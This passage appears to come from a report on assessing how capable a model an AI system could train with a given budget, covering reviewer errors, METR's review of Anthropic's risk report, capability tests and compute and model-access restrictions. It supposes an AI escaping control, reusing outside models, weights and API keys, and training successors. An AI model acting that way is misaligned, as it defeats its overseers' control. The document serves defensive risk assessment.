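| Error | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| Counting a gain twice | Ask which two models each factor compares, and whether a teacher helped to train the newer one |
| Treating typical models as a ceiling | Look for a single model with the same training compute that beats the stated limit |
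| Relying on tests with too few tokens | Compare the token limits in the evidence with the running allowance |
| Correcting training compute with the falling price of running models | Check whether the source measured training FLOP or the price of an answer |
| Giving a monthly quota as the whole budget | Multiply the quota by the length of the claim |
| Missing a teacher or starting model | Search the AI's environment for saved weights, API keys and logs of its own work |
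| Choosing a slow rate to get a late expiry date | Recalculate the date with a rate of 60 times a year |

A reviewer should check the threshold separately from the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The equivalent mistake with a training bound would be to show correctly that the AI can't complete 64 steps when 40 would already be dangerous.

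The 185 is the weakest number in the worked example because it is extrapolated beyond every existing model. Sample size is also a concern, as it was among METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey. A reviewer should ask how many models the extrapolation uses and whether it would have predicted the latest one.

Some of the evidence will be confidential. For the August review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and could redact what METR published. METR could say whether its findings depended on the redactions. A reviewer of a training bound would need similar access to quotas, usage logs and the training compute of unreleased models.

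### Testing the AI or restricting it instead

The assessor could skip the calculation, give the AI $1 million and see what it trains. This test can reveal a specialised model or a shortcut that no scaling law would predict. But it costs as much as the full budget being assessed, and it has the same weaknesses as other tests of the AI's skill.

Results from cheaper tests also have to be extrapolated. In *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, Buntz (2026) reports on a preprint from several universities and AISI. Its agents had about a 330th of the money in this example, so their failure is weak evidence of what they could do with the full amount. The tests are also getting harder to design. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the skills that matter for AI research are becoming harder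 to measure as they improve. The bound can still help to plan the tests. In this example, it suggests putting most of the effort into fine-tuning open models with a closed teacher, since that option has the highest ceiling.

Restricting the AI works better, but only if the restrictions cover both compute and access to other models. If the AI keeps its $1 million but can't download models or learn from outside ones, training from scratch with the best recipe still gives a ceiling of 166, not counting any gain from data the AI writes itself. If it keeps its access but has only $21,000, it can still fine-tune an open model on a small set of a closed model's answers, so the ceiling could stay close to 171. With both restrictions, the AI has $10^{22}$ FLOP. Multiplying that by 50 for the 50-fold saving and by 3 for the AI's own teaching gives the equivalent of $1.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP and a score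 of 148.

That is 37 points below the threshold, compared with 14 in the original example. After the same 5-point deduction, the margin is about 140-fold, which would last 1.8 years at a rate of 16-fold a year, or seven months at 60-fold every six months. But such restrictions may be impossible to impose on an escaped system.

Compute limits also have to tighten as recipes improve. If recipes become 16 times more efficient each year, a quota of 7,000 GPU-hours would have to shrink to about 440 after one year and 27 after two to keep the same ceiling. *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.
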